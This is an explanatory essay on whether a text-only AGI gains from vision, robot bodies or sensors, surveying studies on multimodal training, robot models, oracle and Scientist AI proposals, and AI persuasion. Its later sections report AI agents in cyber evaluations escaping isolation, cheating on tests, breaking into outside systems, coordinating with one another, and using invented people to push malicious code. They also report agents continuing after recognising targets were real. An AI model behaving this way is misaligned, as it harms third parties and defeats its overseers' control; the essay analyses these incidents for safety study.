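Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, found that code, mathematics and science text prepare a language model for sight better than text describing what things look like. They trained language models on different mixtures of text, added sight to each in the same way, and tested them on 16 visual benchmarks. Performance kept improving as they raised the share of text that involves reasoning, up to about 75%. Descriptions of objects, colours and arrangements also helped, but a small amount gave most of the benefit.

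The best text mixture in the search contained about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description. It averaged 32.7% on the visual benchmarks, compared with 30.7% for the worst mixture, so the choice of text made a fairly small difference among the mixtures tested.

Code may help because many visual questions are mostly about applying a rule. In one example, a model must choose which of two rectangles drawn around a fork fits better, given that a good one touches the object's outermost points. A model trained on a lot of code applied this definition better in its explanation. Still, another language model judged only 9.5% of explanations logically sound for the model trained on the most code, up from 4.5% for the one trained on none.

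Text helped much less with plain perception, such as noticing a small object or reading the print on a sign or chart. No particular subject reliably improved these abilities. Text from varied web pages worked best, mainly for small and medium-sized objects. Perception depended more on which vision encoder the model had and on the examples it trained on after getting sight. When Han and colleagues removed the examples that exercised perception, scores fell the most for reading print and charts and for general questions about pictures.

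All these models were small, and their scores were low. In a larger test, two models with 7 billion parameters were each trained on 1 trillion tokens. The one trained on the mixture designed with sight in mind scored 38.6% on the visual benchmarks, compared with 37.3% for the one trained on a mixture chosen purely for language. It also did slightly better on language tests.

A text-only AGI would have read an enormous amount of code and mathematics anyway. If these results hold for larger systems, that reading would prepare it well to reason about camera images, but it would still need plenty of visual training to notice details like the hairline crack in the tap.

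### Does sight help when there is nothing to look at?

People often use mental pictures to solve problems that contain no pictures, such as geometry problems stated in words. If language models did the same, learning to see would make them better at text tasks too.

GPT-4's exam results were an early sign that adding sight does little to improve other thinking. OpenAI tested versions with and without vision on standardised exams, such as those for law school. Chalmers noted that their scores were usually equal or very close, and any lead for the version with vision was small. He suggested that this lead came from a few facts in the training images that were missing from the text. If so, a powerful enough text-only model should do equally well with text describing everything in the images. Chalmers was reasoning from general principles here, and comparing two versions of a commercial product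 is not a controlled experiment.

A model trained on captioned images learns from the captions as well as the pictures, and a simple comparison can't separate the two. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training pairs of models from scratch on the same text and captioned images, but with meaningless filler in place of every image for one model in each pair. Both models still read all the captions.

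The images made almost no difference on ordinary text. The two models' losses never differed by more than about 0.13%, and their average scores on 15 language benchmarks were nearly the same.

Spatial problems described in words were the exception. In the largest pair, with 3 billion active parameters, the model that had seen images scored 44.3% and the other scored 39.9%. The advantage was most consistent for working out where objects are, following a route, and planning a series of moves. In one test, the model has to plan how to stack blocks in a given order, and a single illegal move makes the whole plan fail. On the 385 problems with 5 to 12 blocks, the model that had seen images solved 64 and the other solved 50.

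The gain from images deserves attention, but it is small next to the effect of model size. Without images, the largest model scored about 25 points more than the smallest. The gain was also uneven: only about 1.2 points at the two sizes just below the largest, while at one size the model without images did slightly better. Retraining with different random starting values could shift gaps this small.

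The result fits Chalmers's explanation quite well, since the model without images had less information about how things are arranged in space and did a little worse in that area. The result doesn't test his prediction that written descriptions could make up the difference, because nobody gave that model any descriptions of the images.

#### Sight that arrives later

Wu and colleagues' models saw images from the start. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, looked at models that got their sight afterwards. Their task was to count the rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing. As text, the drawing was a program that listed the end points of each line in a shuffled order:

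draw.line([59.62, 153.53, 109.36, 158.61])

Four such lines make one shape, and the model has to work out which four belong together and then calculate the angles. Someone looking at the finished drawing can see the answer almost immediately.

The researchers compared Qwen 2.5 and a Mistral model with versions that developers had trained further on images. The versions with vision did far better when they got the drawing as a picture. When they got the program, they did no better than the originals, and their internal vectors for the program contained no more visual structure.

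Singh and colleagues then trained a model differently, giving it the program alone and training it to produce the internal vectors it would have had if it had also seen the picture. This training didn't mention counting or give any answers, yet the model became substantially better at counting shapes from the program, even for drawings more complicated than those it had trained on.

These two studies used different tasks and models, and the successful training in the second started from a model that had got its sight late, so they don't show that sight has to come early to help with other thinking. What a model is trained to do with images may matter more than when it first gets them. Most developers train models to answer questions about pictures, which doesn't reward a model for forming a picture when there isn't one.

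*See the Text* (2025) found that a small Qwen model with vision improved more on text benchmarks when its instructions came as images of text than when they came as ordinary text. This result concerns the format of the writing, so it provides little evidence on whether seeing the world helps a model think.

### Can sight make language worse?

The first BabyLM challenge was a competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. One track let entrants add data other than language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that models in this track tended to do worse overall than those in a track limited to a small amount of text. The organisers concluded that learning from several kinds of data at once is difficult in itself. But the entrants chose their own methods, so the extra data may not have caused the lower scores.

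The next challenge had a track for images and text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entrants could use any number of images but no more than 100 million words, and that the organisers also scored their models on language alone. The suggested data was half plain text and half images with text. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) used data from this kind of track and, as its title suggests, tried to preserve the model's language ability by merging, which means combining the parameters of separately trained models.

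When the number of training words is limited, every caption uses up words that could have come from a story or a conversation, and thousands of captions like "a dog on the grass" teach a model little about grammar. Wu and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same words and found no loss of language ability, which suggests that images themselves do little harm. They mention other researchers who are investigating whether the switch to caption-style writing causes the harm.

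DeepSeek claims that its experimental vision model works as well with text as the original, which also suggests that adding sight need not harm language ability. A developer who is still worried can freeze the language model, as Lee and colleagues did with GLM-5.2. Without an image, the frozen model runs exactly as it did before, so its language can't get worse or better.

### What current models still see badly

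A model can do well on a visual test by guessing from the question, as GLM did on MMMU-Pro. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) uses questions whose answers are much harder to guess. Without the image, six open models scored between 1% and 9%. With the image, the results on one set of questions were as follows:

| Model | Score | Score after seeing matching examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48.4% | 56.3% |
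| GPT-5 mini | 46.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.1% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.7% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% | 53.5% |

The larger Qwen model has more than 40 times as many parameters as the smaller one but scored less than 3 points higher. Making the language model larger seems to be an inefficient way to improve its sight, which agrees with the results from GLM and Nemotron. The right-hand column shows that a few examples raised every model's score by at least 7 points without changing what it could see, which suggests that poor vision wasn't the whole problem. None of the five is among the strongest models now available, so the current record is probably higher.

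Models can also lose information when they read text in a picture. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) gives a model the same question twice, once as ordinary text and once as a picture of that text. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 1.6 points lower with the picture, while GPT-5.2 scored 11.7 points lower. Both versions require the same knowledge, so the drop must come from reading the words in the picture and connecting them with the model's knowledge. With GPT-5.2, the man with the leaking tap might have got better advice by typing out a page of the manual than by photographing it.

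## Can a model trained on text learn to control a body, or should the body come first?

A language model with a camera might be able to point out which nut under the sink is leaking, but to tighten the nut it also has to produce movements. A vision-language-action model does this by turning images and an instruction into commands for a robot. Developers usually start with a model trained on text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots. Some researchers want to reverse this order, starting with video and physical interaction and adding language later.

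### From pictures to movements

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, produced movements the same way it produced words. Its developers divided the range of each movement into 256 numbered steps, so the model could output a movement as a short string of numbers. If a gripper can move 20 centimetres at a time, each step is less than a millimetre, so the rounding does little harm. Speed was a bigger problem. An arm with a gripper needs about seven numbers for each command: three for position, three for rotation and one for the fingers. At 50 commands a second, that makes 350 numbers a second, and a large language model produces them one after another. RT-2 managed only a few commands a second.

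Newer models output a whole stretch of movement at once. The π0 family, from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, works this way. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a version with about 5 billion parameters. Given a job under the sink, it would go through these steps:

1. Up to four cameras take pictures, and a vision encoder turns them into vectors. The model also gets earlier frames and the current angles of the robot's joints.
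2. The instruction arrives as text, both for the whole job ("fix the leak") and for the next part of it ("pick up the wrench").
3. A model with 4 billion parameters, which Google had already trained on text and images, processes all of this.
4. A smaller network, called the action expert, reads the larger model's internal vectors and outputs the next 50 commands. For most of the company's robots, that is one second of movement.
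5. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the commands and then switches to a newer plan.

The action expert starts with 50 random commands and corrects them five times:

new commands = old commands + v / 5

Here v is a correction that the network calculates from the old commands, the pictures and the instruction. The random start is useful because there is often more than one good way to move. If half the human demonstrations reach around a bottle on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average will knock the bottle over. With a random start, the movement can end up on either side.

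π0.7 also still uses the older method during training. The large model learns to predict movements as discrete tokens, and corrections from the action expert don't reach it, which makes its training more stable.

### What robots have to learn from robots

When π0.7 is told to "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", it has to infer that the object is a spoon. It could have learned that from the web. The web is much less useful for learning where to put two metal fingers on a spoon or how hard to squeeze. RT-2's developers found that web data let their robot use its existing movements in new situations but didn't teach it new ones.

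Physical movement therefore needs other data. Ai and colleagues used recordings of people operating robots by remote control, earlier models' attempts, and first-person videos of people doing tasks with their hands. Many of the robot recordings showed slow or failed attempts. They labelled recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes, then always prompted the finished model for quality 5 and no mistakes. On a laundry task, adding lower-quality recordings improved the model with these labels, but could make it worse without them.

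Pictures can supply some of the detail that an instruction leaves out. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle, so a second model, trained on web images and videos, can draw what the scene should look like a few seconds later. π0.7 then only has to find movements that lead from the current picture to the drawn one. These pictures were essential when the researchers asked π0.7 to move food from the microwave to the fridge, a task its training recordings showed only in reverse.

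### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar homes

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it trained on, such as making espresso or folding laundry. It succeeds 60–80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them.

π0.7's best result on an unfamiliar combination of robot and task was folding a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms. All the folding data came from other robots, mostly smaller and lighter ones. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert human operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice with remote-controlled robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. It also went beyond replaying recorded movements by gripping the cloth from straight above, which suited the big arms better than the tilted grip people had used on the small ones.

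Tests in unfamiliar homes are harder to interpret. An earlier model, in *π0.5* (2025), put dishes in the sink and laundry in a basket in three real homes that were not in its training data. π0.7 attempted 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, and followed a much larger share of the instructions than its predecessors. But a robot can follow most instructions and still fail many sequences. If it gets each instruction right 90% of the time, independently, it completes a sequence of five only 59% of the time.

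It can also be hard to tell whether a task is new to a model. π0.7's best-known feat is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The team found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer in the training data, plus some air fryer episodes from a public collection. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the public recordings a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task. Ai and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure which tasks are truly unseen when the training data is this large.

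In the air fryer test, the robot rarely completed the whole job from a single command, but it usually succeeded when a person talked it through the steps, such as "open the air fryer". According to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), this guidance raised the success rate from 5% to 95%. The researchers then used the spoken instructions to train a planner, without any new recordings of movements, and it directed the robot about as well as a person had. If words can direct a robot this way, a black-box AGI could give the instructions, provided that someone or something told it what the robot was seeing. It would need no motor skills of its own, just as it needs none to direct the man with the leaking tap.

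Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, also adds movement to the outputs of a general model, Gemini 2.0. Google said the system more than doubled the performance of other leading vision-language-action models in tests of unfamiliar situations. Its successor, Gemini Robotics 1.5, can reason in words before it moves. These claims can't be compared directly with Physical Intelligence's, because each company ran its own tests on its own robots, and robotics still has no widely accepted benchmark.

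Customers don't yet get a robot that works anywhere on the first day. In October, Physical Intelligence announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that outside companies could train its latest models on their own data. The announcement describes a cycle of collecting demonstrations, training, testing and using the failures to decide what to collect next. One robot maker needed four days of this, which is quick by industrial standards, to teach its robot the single job of smoothing the edges of metal parts.

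### General models at the controls

A general model can also control a robot without robot training if the commands are simple enough. In Spinelli and Martins's *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 steered a small wheeled robot towards a toy penguin. After each move, the model received a new photograph and chose one command, either to drive forwards or backwards for a certain time or to turn by a certain angle. The robot touched the penguin in four of five runs and got stuck against a table leg in the other. When the task was to find the penguin and knock it over, the robot succeeded in two of five runs, found the penguin but couldn't topple it in one, and never found it in the other two.

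In one run the robot drove so far that the penguin, which had been on the left of the picture, disappeared from view. GPT-5.1 inferred that the toy was now further to the left and turned that way. Later it lost the penguin again and set off towards a different one in the background. Spinelli and Martins see signs of a world model. They assume that GPT-5.1 had no training related to having a body, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training data to confirm that. They also didn't compare GPT-5.1 with a simpler program. One that turned until it saw a penguin and then drove towards it might have done as well on the touching task.

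Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested a different approach, in which a language model writes a robot's software. In August 2025, eight employees with little robotics experience split into two teams and tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, one more than the team without it. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

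In a follow-up, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the times were:

| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | under 10 minutes |

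Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models' robotics skills in between. But Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the ball back to the start. It could move the dog behind the ball and line it up, but it controlled the pushes poorly. The human teams' programs had failed at this too, although people controlling the dog by hand could do it with some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. The manufacturer's software handled the walking throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether Claude could work out how to move four legs.

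In both experiments, general models do well when something else handles balance and timing, but worse when success depends on correcting a movement while it is happening. A cup that falls off an 80-centimetre table hits the floor in 0.4 seconds. π0.7 switches to a new plan every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so it might just have time to react, while GPT-5.1 would still be processing an image taken before the cup fell.

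### Starting with video

LeCun would start with video and use joint-embedding prediction, in which a model predicts a summary of a scene instead of its pixels. In *V-JEPA 2*, he and his colleagues at Meta built such a model in two stages (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025).

In the first, the model watched more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times as much as a four-year-old has been awake. The researchers hid patches of each clip. An encoder, E, turned the visible patches into vectors, and a predictor, P, used them to guess the vectors of the hidden patches. Training reduced the error

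| P(E(visible patches), positions of hidden patches) − E′(whole clip) |

at the hidden positions. E′ is a copy of the encoder that follows it slowly. Without some such precaution, the system could cheat by giving every video the same vector, which would make its predictions perfect and useless.

The model could now fill in missing parts of a video, but it couldn't predict the effects of a robot's movements. In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor received the current picture, the arm's position and the next movement, and predicted the summary of the next picture. The data had no labels for the arm's task or whether it had succeeded.

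To use the result, someone gives the robot a picture of the goal. The system generates 800 possible movements, predicts what each would lead to, and keeps those that come closest to the goal. It repeats this ten times, makes the best move and starts again. Each move takes 16 seconds to plan, so planning an 18-move task takes about five minutes.

Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that were absent from its training data. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 vision-language-action model, and with a version of Cosmos, which predicts by generating video.

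| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 0% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 0% | 65% |

The figures for Octo and V-JEPA 2 come from 20 attempts at each task, so the true rate behind the 80% could easily be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The Cosmos figures come from ten attempts in one laboratory. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing things than at just grasping them, probably because it was given extra pictures of the intermediate steps for the longer task.

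V-JEPA 2 needed far less robot data than Octo, which had learned from over a million recorded robot movements before training on the same kind of arm. This is good evidence that training on video reduces the need for robot data. It is little evidence on whether language should come first, because Octo wasn't built on a large language model. The comparison with Cosmos supports predicting summaries rather than pixels. But Cosmos took four minutes to plan each move, even though it tested only a tenth as many candidate moves as V-JEPA 2, so some of its failures may be due to too little computing.

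V-JEPA 2 is also far from being able to fold shirts. It needs its goals as pictures, its errors build up when it plans far ahead, and the researchers had to try several camera positions before one worked well. A summary of a scene can also leave out important details, such as a drop forming under a tap, which is small and hard to predict but is what a plumber looks for.

Language can come later in this approach. When Assran and colleagues linked their encoder to a language model, the combined model set records for its size on several video question-answering tests, although the encoder had never trained on words. This result is better than one might expect, given GPT-J's trouble with an encoder trained on images alone, though this time the link involved more than a linear map.

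### The argument from animals

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that current robot models learn in the wrong order. People first acquire a model of the world by moving through it and handling things, and language then builds on that model. Most robot models start with knowledge from language and add sight and movement later.

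The best evidence that the body should come first concerns navigation. As a rat explores an enclosure, "grid cells" in its brain fire at regularly spaced places, which helps the rat keep track of where it is. The same system seems to handle more abstract kinds of space. When rats learn to hold down a lever until a rising tone reaches a certain pitch, some of these cells respond to particular pitches. When people reason about how competent and popular fictional characters are, brain scans show a similar grid-like pattern. Abstract thought may therefore reuse brain systems that evolved for navigation.

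This is a plausible account of how animals came to think, but it doesn't show that a machine has to follow the same path, and text-only models have already reached a high level in mathematics without doing so. The evidence also supports a body-first order less than it seems to, because Pezzulo and colleagues report that much of the grid system is in place before an animal has explored anything, and that movement then aligns it with the world. A developer who starts with text could claim to be doing something similar, using text to build the initial structure and robot data to align it.

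V-JEPA 2 doesn't fully satisfy them either, because it learned from a million hours of internet video, and they object to passive learning from data that somebody else has selected. Starting from video and starting from action are different proposals, and so far only starting from video has been tried on a large scale.

### Simulated bodies

A simulated body lets a system practise acting without a robot, and it fits Goertzel's advice to combine a body with conversation and prepared knowledge. Its main advantage is the amount of experience it can provide. A thousand simulated arms running at normal speed would produce 62 hours of experience in under four minutes, without breaking anything. Unlike video, simulation also lets the system experiment by choosing a movement and seeing what follows.

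A system trained in simulation can learn the simulator's mistakes. If simulated rubber never slips, a robot will grip a real rubber washer too loosely. Engineers often deal with this by randomly varying friction, weight and lighting during training, so that the real world looks like one more variation. This works well for walking, where the important forces are few and well understood. Wet rope, cloth and corroded threads are harder because engineers lack good equations for them.

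A learned world model could stand in for some of the missing equations. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, generates a world from a written description, and a user or a program can move around in it in real time. No programmer has to specify every object in a generated world, but the world can look right and behave wrongly. Cosmos is a warning, since it was trained on 20 million hours of video but was of little use for picking up a cup. Simulated practice is probably most useful after learning from text or video and before a shorter period with a real robot. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), by the DeepCybo Team, mixes simulated experience with human demonstrations and robot recordings in its final stage.

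### Comparing the orders

| | Text first | Perception first | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supply | Plenty of text, few robot recordings | Plenty of video, but without the commands behind the movements | Ideally needs words, pictures and movements for the same events |
| Cost | Low for anyone who already has a language model | A new video model, then language as well | High, because the text training has to be done again |
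| Speed of testing | Fast for reasoning, slow once a robot is involved | Fast for predictions about video, slow for robots | Slow, since a change to one part can affect the others |
| Risk of wrong foundations | Categories that suit talking may not suit handling things | Summaries may drop details that matter | It may be hard to tell which data caused a fault |

The cost of training depends greatly on what a developer already has. Physical Intelligence started from a vision-language model that Google gives away. Assran and colleagues estimate that training their video model on long, high-resolution clips from the start would have taken one graphics chip about 60 years. Starting with short, low-resolution clips cut that time by a factor of about eight. The owners of a finished black-box AGI have already paid for its text training, so starting again would make sense only if text had left the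 system with mistakes that later training couldn't correct.

Nobody has shown that the body should come first. The best test would be to train three models of the same size, one first on text, one first on video and one first on both, then give them all the same robot data and compare them in the same unfamiliar homes. If the text-first model stayed behind however much robot data it got, that would suggest that text is a poor foundation for controlling a body. If it started behind but caught up, the order would mainly affect how much robot data the model needs.

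The evidence is uneven. The text-first approach has produced the most impressive robots, but it has also received a great deal of investment, and π0.7 gets some of its ability from an image-generating model trained on web images and video. The perception-first approach has one good result on data efficiency, for simple tabletop tasks. There is very little evidence from robots about training on everything together. *PhysBrain 1.5* learns to predict words, movements and images with a single method, but it starts from an existing vision-language model. It averages 72.5 on 28 tests of understanding physical situations, about level with GPT-6 Astra, but its evidence on movement consists of selected examples.

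None of these tests included a system trained only on text, since all the models here that control or program robots had also learned from images. The owners of a text-only AGI could first add sight, as researchers did with GLM-5.2, and then train it on robot recordings. They could also leave movement to a separate robot model that the AGI directs in words.

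## Is an AI without sensors safer?

The simplest reason to think a black-box AGI safer than a machine with a body is that it can't physically injure anyone directly. Unless its owners connect it to a network or a robot, it affects the world only through what people do after reading its answers.

People can also read a text-only program's inputs and outputs. A supervisor reading a chat about a leaking tap can see what information the program had and what advice it gave, whereas most supervisors would learn very little from a log of 50 arm movements a second. Leaving out sensors also reduces how much private information the program collects. A household robot's camera records visitors, letters on the table and the child in the next room. Users still type very private things into chatbots, so leaving out the camera mainly protects the people around them, who never chose to share anything with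 the program.

Starting without sensors also gives developers time to study how a system reasons before it can see or handle objects. Their findings may not hold after they add sight, because they usually train the language model further at that stage, which can change its behaviour. Freezing the model, as researchers did with GLM-5.2, avoids this problem for conversations without images, but text tests still can't show how the system will respond to input from a camera.

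### Oracles and the Scientist AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "oracle" for a system that only answers questions and leaves its owners to decide what to do with the answers. The definition concerns what a system does, so an oracle could have any number of cameras. A black-box AGI in a chat window seems to fit this definition, but it would stop being an oracle once it could spend money or send emails by itself, even if it had no camera.

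Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a relative of the oracle that would also have no goals. They call it a Scientist AI. One part, a world model, would generate theories about what caused the things it has observed. The other part would take a question X and a possible answer Y, and use those theories to estimate

P(Y | X)

which is the probability that Y is true, given X. If X asks why the tap still leaks at the base after a new washer, and Y is "the packing nut is loose", the output might be 0.7. Each pair has one correct probability according to the world model, so a perfectly trained system couldn't choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Real training would only come close to that probability, and reducing the remaining error is part of the research plan.

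Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the range of things a system can do). They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would remove most of the risk. They don't list senses separately, but senses matter because observations help a system work out its own place in the world. A text-only system can get some of this information from dates, instructions and error messages.

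Withholding sensors, goals and network access from an AI are three separate safeguards. A Scientist AI could learn from telescopes and weather stations and still have no goals. Bengio and colleagues think that training on people's ratings typically makes a language model goal-directed, so a chatbot without sensors can still have goals.

Users can also supply the goals that a Scientist AI lacks. Someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to achieve some aim, carry out each answer and report the result, so that the person and the program together acted as an agent. Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of the system to estimate the risk of harm from each answer and block those that are too risky, but they accept that such measures also need the support of laws.

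### What words can do

A program that can only talk still has influence if people act on what it says. Bengio and colleagues observe that the leader of an organisation could do the whole job remotely. They expect that a rogue AI without robots could influence politicians or pay people to carry out tasks.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of influence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved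 opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Later, 43 of them trained for another eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. Their average effect rose to 9.7 points, but the gain could have been due to chance, and the AI's was still 4.1 points higher.

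In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity for seven years raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. This weakens the argument that a readable channel makes an AI safer, because a supervisor can read every word and still believe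 false claims. Limiting how much the system writes and how fast might be a partial remedy, whether or not it has sensors.

The effects faded. Among the participants who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. Because the AI was following instructions to persuade them, the experiments show how much influence text allows, but not whether a system would try to use it on its own initiative. They also didn't test people who talk to the same system every working day, as the operator of a black-box AGI might.

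### Reach without a body

A network connection gives a system much more reach than a chat window. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. The tests ran in computing environments that were supposed to have no internet access, but the AI agents reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and also got into a customer's application at another cloud company. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

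Nobody had told the agents to do this. Most were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers, and many were stuck on problems that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that should have worked separately also exchanged messages and adopted one another's aims. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that it had to improve the models' behaviour and the safeguards around them.

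Anthropic then searched its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a misunderstanding with an outside partner left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the models the right aims. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed.

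In a separate incident, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). In one run, it tried to add malicious code to a stranger's software project. When the maintainer refused, it invented several people to vouch for the code, but the maintainer refused again.

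None of these intrusions needed a camera, a microphone or a robot. They also show that a readable channel gives little protection when nobody reads it in time. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' messages and internet use in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

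Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. At a minute each, one person would need more than 900 years to read them without a break, so Anthropic used an automatic scan to pick out 9.2 million and had Claude review those. The written record still let investigators reconstruct what the models had been thinking, but at this scale other AI systems do most of the routine reading.

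The incidents also weaken the argument that there would be time to study a system first. The companies were running these tests to find out what their models could do, and the tests themselves caused the harm.

### Mistaking a real target for a test

Anthropic had told its models in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. When the models came across real systems, they assumed at first that these were part of the exercise. Each model responded differently to evidence that the systems were real.

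Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but it didn't stop in any of them. In two runs, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise anyway.

Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious software would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers around it showed the year as 2026. The date was correct, but it may have looked wrong because a model's training data ends before anybody uses the model. The software ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.

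The third model, which Anthropic was using only for internal research, noticed that a system it had broken into was unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

A system that learns about the world only from what it is given has trouble checking that information. OpenAI's agents had the same trouble with other sources. Some read a public description of their test and concluded that the right answer alone would not earn them credit, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer. OpenAI's own version of the test had no such rule. Another agent hesitated over an action it recognised as unauthorised, until a second agent sent it a message to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. A Scientist AI is supposed to avoid such errors by treating "somebody said the target was simulated" as something it has observed and "the target is simulated"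 as a claim that may be false.

Cameras would probably have made little difference to the intrusions. A server room looks much the same whether the company that owns it is real or invented. Video also reaches a model as data, so a model that treated a correct date as staged could treat video the same way. The research model reached the correct conclusion from digital evidence alone.

More evidence might not have been enough anyway. Infobae reports that Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from the transcript. When the researchers added a warning about harm to real people before the attack began, Mythos 5 launched it in 13% of replays, down from 83%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this only to 5%. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project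 in test* that AISI found the model often acknowledged the harm and went ahead. For its own July cases, Anthropic suggests a prompt that clearly states which systems are off limits, a much simpler precaution than a camera.

Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved, or the models may have noticed they were being evaluated. If they noticed, they might not behave as well in a situation they believed was real.

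Sensors are more useful when the doubtful claim is about something physical. Suppose the man with the leaking tap types that he has shut off the water. Assume that one person in ten in his position hasn't, and that people report this wrongly 5% of the time. After his message, the chance that the water is still on is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.006

or about 1 in 170. If a pressure sensor with the same error rate also indicates that the water is off, the chance drops to about 1 in 3,250. Asking the man again would help much less, because if he has turned the wrong valve he will probably give the same answer. The sensor is valuable because its errors are independent of his, and much of that value would disappear if he had to read the sensor and type in the result himself.

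### What perception adds

A system that can see can also watch people. Russell Wald, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warns that AI systems able to analyse the real world could greatly strengthen surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to The Decoder's *Researchers warn US politics is repeating its ChatGPT mistake with world models*. Perception adds this danger even if the AI has no body and only answers questions, because police could use it to recognise faces in a city's camera feeds, and an army could use it to pick out targets for weapons it already has.

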